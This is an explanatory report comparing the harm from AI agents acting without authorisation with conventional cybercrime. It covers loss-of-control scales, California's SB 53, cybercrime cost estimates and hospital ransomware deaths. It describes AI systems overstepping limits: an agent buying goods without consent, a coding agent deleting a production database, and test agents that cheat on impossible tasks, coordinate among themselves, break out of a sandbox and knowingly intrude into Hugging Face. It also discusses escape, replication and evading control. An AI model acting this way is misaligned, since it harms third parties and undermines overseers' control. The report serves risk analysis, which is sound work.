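# Would AI systems acting outside human control cause worse harm than cybercrime?

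## What does the claim say, and what would make a harm worse than cybercrime?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. The Indian Express explains in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that agents can read email, browse the web, write code and operate other programs with little human intervention. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had done things nobody had authorised. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The disclosures drew public attention to a claim by some researchers and developers that AI systems acting without human permission could do worse harm than criminals who use AI.

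The claim compares conventional cybercrime with uncontrolled AI. Conventional cybercrime is intrusion, theft, fraud, extortion and sabotage committed by computer under human direction, with or without AI tools. An uncontrolled AI is an AI system whose unsanctioned behaviour no responsible person can direct or stop at that moment. Cybercrime has a long record of real victims. The evidence on uncontrolled AI consists of a few real incidents, a number of tests, and a good deal of argument about future systems. These carry different weight, because a break-in at a real company is actual harm, the same break-in on a mock network shows only capability, and a scenario in which agents bring down a national power grid is, so far, an argument.

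### Misuse, accident and unsanctioned behaviour

Misuse is harm that a person does by deliberately using an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a letter in the style of the victim's bank. An accident is harm that nobody intends and that happens because the system gets its job wrong. For example, a transcription tool writes 50 milligrams where the doctor dictated 15. Unsanctioned behaviour is action that neither the developer nor the user asked for or allowed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, describe a user who told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought it, although OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as buying goods.

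Researchers often sort AI risks by intent into accidents and misuse, but Operator's purchase fits neither label well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also sorts risks by competence, meaning whether a model fails at something people want or succeeds at something they don't want. The transcription error was a failure, while the purchase was an unwanted success because the checkout worked. Most of the worry about uncontrolled AI concerns unwanted successes, because harm on the scale of organised crime usually takes skill, though Stix and colleagues also count plain malfunctions among the possible triggers of a disaster.

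Some critics object to describing agents as "going rogue". A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". A scholar of technology law, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, argues that such headlines make the agents seem beyond their makers' control, when the makers had left the limits unspecified and should have expected software to try every route to its goal. This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how much harm can follow, because a company may be able to switch an agent off but not know that it has reason to. Until somebody looks, the agent is uncontrolled in the sense defined above. Once somebody notices, the developer can stop an agent running on its own machines, but it may not be able to stop a copy running on a stranger's server.

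### What "worse" can mean

People who say that uncontrolled AI could be worse than cybercrime may mean that it could cause a different kind of harm, more of the same harm, or harm that is harder to reverse. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A harm differs in kind from cybercrime if cybercrime has no counterpart to it. Criminals empty bank accounts and shut down hospital computers, but no gang has left people in general unable to correct the machines they depend on. Anyone who argues from a difference in kind still has to explain why the new harm matters, because a new harm can be trivial. An example would be an AI agent filling an abandoned web forum with gibberish on its own initiative.

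A claim about amount is easier to state but harder to establish, because cybercrime already causes so much harm. It also depends on whether one counts harm in a typical year or expected harm, which is the sum of each possible event's probability times its size. As an invented example, suppose agents cause $1 billion of damage in an ordinary year, and each year there is also a 1-in-200 chance of an event that costs $20 trillion. The expected harm is then $1 billion plus $100 billion a year, and about 99% of it comes from an event that will probably not happen in any given decade. The part of expected harm that comes from rare, very large events is called tail risk. Two people can agree about every incident so far and still disagree a hundredfold about the total, because those incidents provide so little evidence of how likely the rare event is.

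Reversibility matters for both. A bank can refund a customer and a hospital can restore its records from a backup, but deaths cannot be undone. According to Chin, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse as a separate feature of systemic risk, alongside significant impact, speed and a tendency to cascade.

Whichever sense of "worse" someone chooses, the claim needs additional harm, meaning harm that would not have occurred if the same AI had been available only to people, criminals included. Suppose an uncontrolled agent locks up a hospital's records. Patients suffer and the harm is real. But if a gang with the same model would have attacked the same hospital that month, the absence of human control added nothing to the damage. One can write the quantity as a difference:

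additional harm = harm when the AI serves people and also sometimes acts without permission − harm when the AI only serves people

Better hacking skill in a model raises both terms, so a test that shows this skill does not by itself show that the difference is large. The difference must come from things an uncontrolled system would do that a person using the same system would not or could not do. It can be negative if an agent's harmless intrusion leads a company to fix a security flaw that thieves would have found later.

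### Five categories of harm

People fear five kinds of harm from uncontrolled AI: theft, fraud and intrusion; large-scale disruption; mass casualties; deception and manipulation; and lasting loss of control. Each can happen only if four conditions are met at once. The first is capability, which Stix and colleagues take to mean the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. The second is propensity, or what the system tends to do without being asked. The third is opportunity, which covers the tools, accounts, permissions and connections within its reach. The fourth is a failure of defence, in which nobody, including the developer and the victim, stops the process in time.

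| Harm | Capability | Propensity | Opportunity | Failure of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fraud and intrusion | Getting into real systems, or tricking the people who run them | Doing so unasked, for instance as a shortcut to an assigned goal | Internet access, accounts, means of payment | Developer and victim notice too late to prevent the loss |
| Large-scale disruption | Disabling many systems, or one on which many others depend | Carrying on to the point of damage, with no ransom in view | A route into power, telecoms, cloud or payment systems | Operators cannot isolate the damage, and repairs take long |
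| Mass casualties | Expert-level work on a weapon, or on sabotage of a dangerous facility | Pursuing a lethal result, or continuing despite one | People, materials or machines for the physical steps | Suppliers, police and health services all miss it or respond too late |
| Deception and manipulation | Misleading or persuading people, singly or in large numbers | Deceiving without an instruction to deceive | Channels to many people, or to a few powerful ones | Targets do not check, and platforms do not step in |
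| Lasting loss of control | Evading oversight and shutdown against determined opposition | Resisting correction steadily, over a long period | Computing power, or a role that people cannot do without | Every fallback fails, including physical disconnection |

All four conditions must hold. If they are independent and each has a one in ten chance, they will coincide once in 10,000 cases, but whether they are independent is one of the main points in dispute. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate badly informed users into granting them further access. Capability would then create opportunity, and the same skill could weaken the defence, so multiplying four small probabilities may give far too low a result. The opposite mistake is to treat evidence for one condition as evidence for all of them.

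That mistake is easy to make with the mass-casualties row. Chin describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a malicious person intentionally using a capable model to attack more efficiently. Studies of whether models help with such weapons are therefore mainly evidence about misuse. An argument about uncontrolled AI that uses these studies also needs some reason to think a system would attempt such an attack when no person wanted it to.

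Lists of dangers often include persistence and autonomous replication beside these five, but they affect the amount of harm rather than being separate kinds of harm. A persistent system keeps running despite efforts to remove it. Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. A thousand idle copies on hijacked servers would use some of the owners' electricity and computing time but do little other harm. As a rough model, total harm is *h* × *n* × *t*, where *h* is the harm each copy does per day, *n* is the number of copies and *t* is the number of days they run. Replication raises *n* and persistence raises *t*. The total stays small if *h* is close to zero, but it can become very large if each copy commits even modest fraud. Lasting loss of control is a separate category because people lose the ability to correct AI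 systems, which they value apart from any harm a surviving copy may do.

### Degrees and types of lost control

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how serious the situation must be to count. Stix and colleagues compare two that were developed through wide consultation. The EU Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which, read literally, covers Operator's purchase. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which excludes nearly everything that products on the market have done.

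To find out what researchers mean by loss of control in practice, the Apollo team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the cost, and the team placed those on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the system from doing further damage and to interrupt the harmful process it has begun. It differs from irreversibility, because a process that is easy to interrupt can still do permanent harm. In the team's comparison, interrupting a row of falling dominoes does not stand the fallen ones up again. The resulting taxonomy, set out in their loss-of-control playbook, has three degrees.

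*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can stop easily and cheaply. Examples are Operator's purchase and a coding system that wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this group. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports barely function until people take the systems offline and begin a slow recovery. The other four scenarios are *strict loss of control*, which is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. Whether anything like it could happen is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

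The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses. The Apollo team started with the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 United States government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, then adjusted it for inflation. They could have chosen a lower figure, since the same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

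One weakness of the method is that it doesn't measure persistence separately from cost. The scenarios contained so little information about persistence that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, so the diagram ranks events by cost alone. An event's position on either axis is 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts $1.4 billion at 62 and the most expensive outcomes, at $550 trillion, at 100. Ten points mean a roughly thirtyfold rise in cost. An AI copy that nobody could remove but that had so far done little damage would count as a deviation, although it would be the clearest example of lost control on the chart. Stix and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call loss of control a creeping problem, in which control may be gone well before any harm shows.

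Apollo concludes that deviation should not count as loss of control, and that no AI event had qualified as of writing in 2025. Other scales set a lower threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), put three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2 of its loss-of-control schema. On Apollo's test, the same incidents would be deviations unless they cost more than $1.4 billion. A headline that "AI agents got out of control" and a reply that "no loss of control has occurred" can therefore both be true if they use different scales.

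Events can also be sorted by what the system does, regardless of the damage. Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He holds that the first two have already happened, while the other two remain hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports a 2026 case of trickery, in which models being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get people to insert malware into an open-source software project. Of the four types, breaking in is closest to what criminals already do. Sourbut puts the yearly damage from cybercrime and malicious software in the trillions of dollars but calls it largely manageable, because much of defence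 consists of finding and patching weaknesses at least as fast as attackers find them.

An AI system breaks out when it leaves the closed environment its developer meant to keep it in. This can happen with or without breaking in. An agent with ordinary internet access can break into a company without breaking out of anything, and an agent can leave a test environment and then do nothing. The agents in the Hugging Face case both broke out and broke in. Safety researchers commonly use "full escape" to mean that the model itself is running on computers its developer does not control, so the developer can no longer shut it off. In computer security, an insider is someone who abuses legitimate access, like a corrupt bank clerk, and an AI system in that position would not need to break in. Full escape therefore mainly affects how long a harm could last, while insider infiltration mainly affects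 whether the usual defences would detect it.

### Where the rules draw the line

Lawmakers and companies have had to set thresholds before this debate is settled. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025; AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act concerns "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. An earlier draft set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people, according to a summary by a California State Assembly committee.

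Size alone is not enough under the act. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The clause on weapons deals largely with misuse. The clause on oversight covers uncontrolled AI and describes it almost entirely in the vocabulary of ordinary crime. This is practical because courts know what theft and extortion look like, and nobody has to prove anything about a machine's aims. But murder and theft in criminal law depend on the offender's state of mind, and the act has no rule for what should stand in for that in a model. The wording also affects the comparison with cybercrime. If an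 unsupervised agent extorts money, the conduct counts as extortion under the clause, just as it would if a gang had done it. The difference is that the agent has no supervisor, and any claim that the agent is worse has to rest on how much harm it does or how reversible that harm is.

Only the clause on evading control covers something that doesn't obviously belong in a list of computer crimes. Under the act, a model that evaded its developer's control would still not present a catastrophic risk unless it posed a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The act therefore treats escape as a possible cause of harm, much as the *h* × *n* × *t* model does.

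SB 53 sets a lower bar for reporting. Developers must tell the state within 15 days about a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes any death or bodily injury. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception is reportable even if it causes no damage. The act does not define loss of control, but the reporting clause that uses the phrase covers only death and injury, so it would not apply to an agent that stole $10 million without hurting anyone.

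Two of the act's exclusions resemble the test of additional harm. A developer need not count risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, or harm to which the model did not materially contribute. But these exclusions use a world in which the model made no difference as the baseline, while the test of additional harm uses the same model under human control. The claim is harder to defend under that test because criminals can still use the model in the baseline case.

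The EU Code, in Chin's summary, names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list largely overlaps with the five categories above, with theft and disruption both under cyber offence. Under the characteristics that Chin and Stix and colleagues cite from the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale, but there is no minimum number of deaths or sum of money. This leaves room for judgement and allows loss of control to count as a risk in itself, whereas California requires it to lead to casualties or losses.

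Companies set their own thresholds for harm in safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because words such as "severe" came with no measurable condition. OpenAI does quantify severe harm in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, defining it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

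If an escaped agent destroyed $2 billion of property and injured nobody, the event would be large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. On Apollo's scale, it would barely qualify as bounded loss of control, the category above deviation. The damage would be about a hundredth of the smallest financial loss that could count as severe harm under OpenAI's wording.

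## How much harm does conventional cybercrime do?

The most prominent count of cybercrime losses comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, mostly in the United States. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). People aged 60 or over reported $7.7 billion of those losses.

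Fraud made up about 85% of losses, and criminals took most of the money by persuading victims to send it. Investment scams took $8.6 billion, business email compromise $3.0 billion and fake technical support $2.1 billion. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets an employee to pay the wrong account. Cryptocurrency investment scams alone cost victims $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams, and the loss figures don't include the harm to those people.

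The FBI groups five other crime types as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and the hijacking of phone numbers. Losses from these come to about $518 million, or 2.5% of the total. That figure understates how much hacking contributes to losses, because fraudsters often use stolen personal data. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) counts online fraud as cybercrime partly for this reason.

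### Why nobody knows the total

Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, from about 3,600 complaints, and calls the figure "artificially low". The figure normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help with repairs. Some victims don't report a loss amount, and reports made directly to FBI field offices aren't counted. A single ransomware attack in 2024, on the American payment processor Change Healthcare, cost about fifty times the FBI's 2025 total, even by an early estimate.

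Many victims never complain to the FBI in the first place. The then head of IC3 estimated that only 10% to 12% of American victims had done so in 2016, and Lukosiute and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, cite British figures of similar size. They use the lower share to work out a rough world total from the 2024 losses, multiplying by 10 for unreported crime and by 3.8 because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one:

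$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = about $631 billion

Applying the same multipliers to the 2025 losses gives about $790 billion, but the result depends heavily on a guess about what share of crimes victims report. If they reported 90%, the 2024 losses would imply only about $70 billion worldwide. People who lose a lot may also be more likely to report it, and if so, multiplying by ten overstates the total. Victims also get some of the money back, since the FBI can freeze or recover roughly 70% of the funds in certain domestic email-compromise cases.

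GovAI's preferred estimate relies on surveys, which can count victims who never reported the crime. GovAI scaled up a British government survey of businesses and an American academic survey of individuals to the whole world, then added spending on security. The total is roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, and another $100 billion in security spending. The report has not been peer reviewed, and extrapolating from two rich countries to the rest of the world is a strong assumption. The estimate also leaves out interrupted business, stolen intellectual property, lost trust and deaths. It is still a better baseline than most, because readers can check each step and replace any number they think is wrong.

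Some estimates are much larger. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm, expected cybercrime to cost $10.5 trillion in 2025, which would be nearly a tenth of everything the world produces in a year. Cybercrime Magazine's *Society Bears A Huge Cybercrime Burden* (2025) repeated the forecast that November. But the forecast is a projection from one weakly supported number. It starts from $3 trillion in 2015 and assumes growth of 15% a year over the five years to 2025, as ITPro's *Cyber crime costs predicted to hit $10.5 trillion per year by 2025* explains. In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, Warner (2021), an academic who had examined the firm's earlier forecast of $6 trillion, traced the $3 trillion to a single Microsoft blog post.

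Security companies benefit from alarming figures, and their estimates have changed widely. McAfee, which sells security software, put the cost for 2008 at over $1 trillion and later cut its estimate to $300 billion (Morgan 2020, *McAfee Vastly Underestimates the Cost of Cybercrime*). Some high estimates come from outside the industry. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, economic models that the RAND Corporation published in 2018 gave estimates from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. In his essay on rogue AI, Sourbut assumes trillions a year, which is above GovAI's whole interval.

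Scepticism that earlier studies had hyped the problem also led the UK Ministry of Defence to request an academic study. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) was what the team believed to be the first systematic study. It separated old crimes that had moved online from new ones, and direct losses from the cost of defence. Clayton (2020), a member of the team, summarises the results per person as hundreds of dollars for tax and benefit fraud, tens of dollars for banking and similar fraud that had moved online, and about ten cents for cybercrime in the narrow sense. Defence cost about $100 per person. When the team repeated the study in 2019 for *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the pattern was much the same, and about half of all property crime was now online.

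The 2019 study concludes that societies should spend less in anticipation of cybercrime and more on responding to it, including by prosecuting the people who run criminal infrastructure (reproduced in Schneier 2019, *The Cost of Cybercrime*). The amount spent on defence also matters for the comparison with AI, because fear of uncontrolled agents could make companies spend heavily on protection even if no agent ever caused them a loss.

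On GovAI's baseline, a 20% rise in damage would add $100 billion a year, enough to reach the damage thresholds in some AI companies' safety frameworks, and a 2% rise would add $10 billion. Nobody could detect either rise in the yearly totals, because the uncertainty about those totals is much larger. If AI agents acting without permission were already adding a few billion dollars of damage a year, investigators would have to find it by examining individual incidents.

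### The most expensive attacks

In June 2017 Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, released NotPetya. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, describes it as a wiper (a program that destroys data) disguised as ransomware. It demanded payment, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The White House put the worldwide cost at $10 billion, of which about $560 million fell on Ukraine. The drug company Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccines from the American national stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malware Attacks Impact Operations and Bottom Line*. Merck reported a loss of $300 million for one quarter and expected a similar loss in the next. The shipping company Maersk recovered faster. Its chairman said staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days.

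WannaCry had spread around the world a month earlier. It damaged more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries and cost between $4 billion and $8 billion, according to Atlas Magazine's *Cyber-attacks, a worrisome risk for insurers and reinsurers*. The victims included Renault, FedEx and the German railways, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. A security researcher found a way to halt the spread on the first day, but the cleanup took much longer. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. If they are right, WannaCry was both a state attack and an attempt at extortion, since it demanded ransoms.

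A criminal gang attacked Change Healthcare in February 2024. The company handles claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and many of them could not process claims normally for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage. A forecast from April 2024 put the cost to UnitedHealth at up to $1.6 billion, but the company later reported about $3.1 billion for the year.

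Jaguar Land Rover, the British car maker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and made no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. It did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility.

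The baseline includes NotPetya, a state attack, because this report counts any attack directed by people. Lukosiute and colleagues also include state espionage and sabotage, since they define cybercrime by method and target. Leaving states out would leave fewer very large events in the record but hardly change the yearly total, which is mainly fraud. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, estimates that cyber catastrophes caused by states did $40 billion of damage over 26 years, less than a tenth of GovAI's estimate of what all cybercrime costs in a single year.

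### Is there a ceiling on the damage?

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects 93 published cost estimates for 24 cyber events between 1998 and 2024. Each event had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The estimates Johansmeyer chose add up to about $356 billion, or some $13 billion a year over 27 years. That is under 3% of GovAI's yearly figure for cybercrime as a whole. So far, these large events have contributed little of the harm, and most of it has come from a vast number of ordinary crimes.

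The largest events are also old. SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, two programs that spread by email, each cost about $73 billion in 2025 dollars. The years 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of the total. No event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion, although NotPetya came close at $13 billion after inflation. Johansmeyer puts losses in 2003, the worst year, at over $130 billion, compared with $320 billion from natural disasters in 2024. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a set of slides for a talk at Columbia University, puts the 2024 disaster losses at $635.8 billion, which makes the gap wider. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb cyber catastrophes and that governments should put more effort into recovery.

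Johansmeyer acknowledges that his data are weak. Many estimates come from popular lists of famous viruses that probably copied one another. Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear, was the only source for eight events, and he describes his figure for the 1998 Chernobyl virus as close to guesswork. His list also includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, an accident caused by a faulty software update. If the old estimates are exaggerated, his case is stronger, because past catastrophes caused even smaller losses than he reports. Other choices weaken his case by lowering his totals. He excludes large losses from attacks on a single victim, probably including ones like the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and he counts Change Healthcare at roughly half of what UnitedHealth later reported.

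A more serious problem is that future losses could exceed the largest so far. Johansmeyer allows in *Rewriting History* that a far more extreme event remains possible, but he titled an earlier War on the Rocks article "Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes". Twenty-four events are too few to justify "always". Past losses also depended on what attackers wanted, not only on what they could do. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a government has to think about retaliation. The data cannot show how much of the apparent limit on losses comes from resilient systems and how much from human restraint, and only the resilience of those systems would limit the harm from an uncontrolled AI.

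### Deaths in hospitals

Cybercrime already harms people physically. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to claims under Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later, rather than with all other hospitals, because hospitals with weak security may also be short of money or staff.

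Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Studying patients already admitted makes sense because hospitals under attack often divert ambulances, which changes the mix of new arrivals.

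During a ransomware attack, the death rate among hospitalised Medicare patients rises from around three in 100 to around four, according to the team's earlier work, reported by SecureWorld (2024). The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or roughly seven to eleven a year. The total number of deaths is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance or none.

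An older study found a similar result but is harder to interpret. Researchers at Vanderbilt University examined more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered some kind of data breach. They found that the breached hospitals had as many as 36 additional deaths per 10,000 heart attacks a year, and that patients there with suspected heart attacks waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram (reported in Krebs 2019). The researchers linked the delays to the hospitals' efforts to repair the breach, so part of the harm may have come from the repairs.

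A British investigation linked one cyberattack to a particular patient's death. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. No one has shown that the patient would have lived without the attack.

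### Crime and espionage that use AI

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. Criminals used AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once and to make fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. Business email compromise involving AI cost $30 million, and "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, cost over $5 million. Ransomware complaints that mentioned AI recorded no losses.

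These figures could be too high or too low. The FBI applies the label whenever a complaint refers to AI, even if the fraud did not depend on it, and many victims never learn that a scammer used AI. Still, the figures show that criminals' use of AI is already part of the baseline for judging the harm from uncontrolled AI.

AI has also done much of the work in an apparent state espionage campaign. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group got into a small number of the organisations and took data. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to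 six decision points in each campaign. The agent made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic is the main source for this account, and it did not estimate the cost of the damage.

GTG-1002 was misuse, because people picked the targets and decided how far to go. Misuse of this kind leaves less additional harm for an uncontrolled agent to cause, because a group that gives an agent most of the work already gets much of the speed and scale that people fear from an agent acting on its own.

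North Korean hackers are the leading example of large-scale theft by intrusion. In February 2025 the FBI held North Korea responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind at the time. The FBI had earlier blamed North Korean hackers for taking about $620 million from the network behind the online game Axie Infinity in 2022 and $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024. The Bybit theft alone exceeded the total losses in 2025 complaints to IC3 that mentioned AI, and it was nearly three times the $518 million that IC3 recorded for its five cyber-threat crimes.

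The table below shows the baseline. The dollar figures under "typical" are averages, which a few very large losses raise, so most victims lose less. The table has no row for lasting loss of control because cybercrime has never caused it.

| Harm | Typical | Large | Worst recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by deception | About $39,000 per fraud complaint to the FBI | About $117,000 per complaint of cryptocurrency investment fraud | $7.2 billion in one year from cryptocurrency investment fraud, over 61,559 complaints |
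| Theft by intrusion | About $110,000 per data-breach complaint to the FBI | $308 million to $620 million (DMM Bitcoin, Axie Infinity) | $1.5 billion (Bybit, state attack) |
| Disruption | A hospital treats 17% to 24% fewer patients for a week and recovers within three | About $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion (Jaguar Land Rover, Change Healthcare) | $10 billion (NotPetya, state attack); $37 billion to $38 billion each for SoBig and MyDoom, before inflation and on weaker evidence |
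| Deaths | None | One death with an attack as a contributing factor (Synnovis) | 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years, from all ransomware attacks on American hospitals together |

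## What harm have AI agents acting without permission done so far?

By mid-November 2026, AI agents acting without permission had broken into real companies, read private data, deleted databases and sent money to the wrong place. No confirmed case had caused a death or losses close to those of the largest cyberattacks. Most of the break-ins happened while developers were testing how well their models could hack. Researchers have counted more deletions and wrong payments than break-ins, and these mostly happened in ordinary use.

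### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI intended each agent to work in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in its public products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards.

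Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed other agents running at the same time. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

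OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the tests, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up this check. If so, the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking Hugging Face.

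Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 "workers", the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users. They took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also edited one private repository, but the edit never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI calculates that the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

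They did much less damage than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later finding that the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

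Most of the known cost was repair work. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. During its investigation, safeguards blocked commercial AI models from processing the attack commands in its logs, so it used an open model on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, says the repairs occupied the security team for two weeks. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no cost. As a generous guess, fifty people at $2,000 a day for fourteen days would cost $1.4 million, before any fees for outside experts. That is a thousandth of the Apollo team's threshold for loss of control.

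Heavy agent activity also made an internal software service at OpenAI unavailable on 4 July. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines and opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about five days of the first command, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but it took longer to discover that they were its own. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face.

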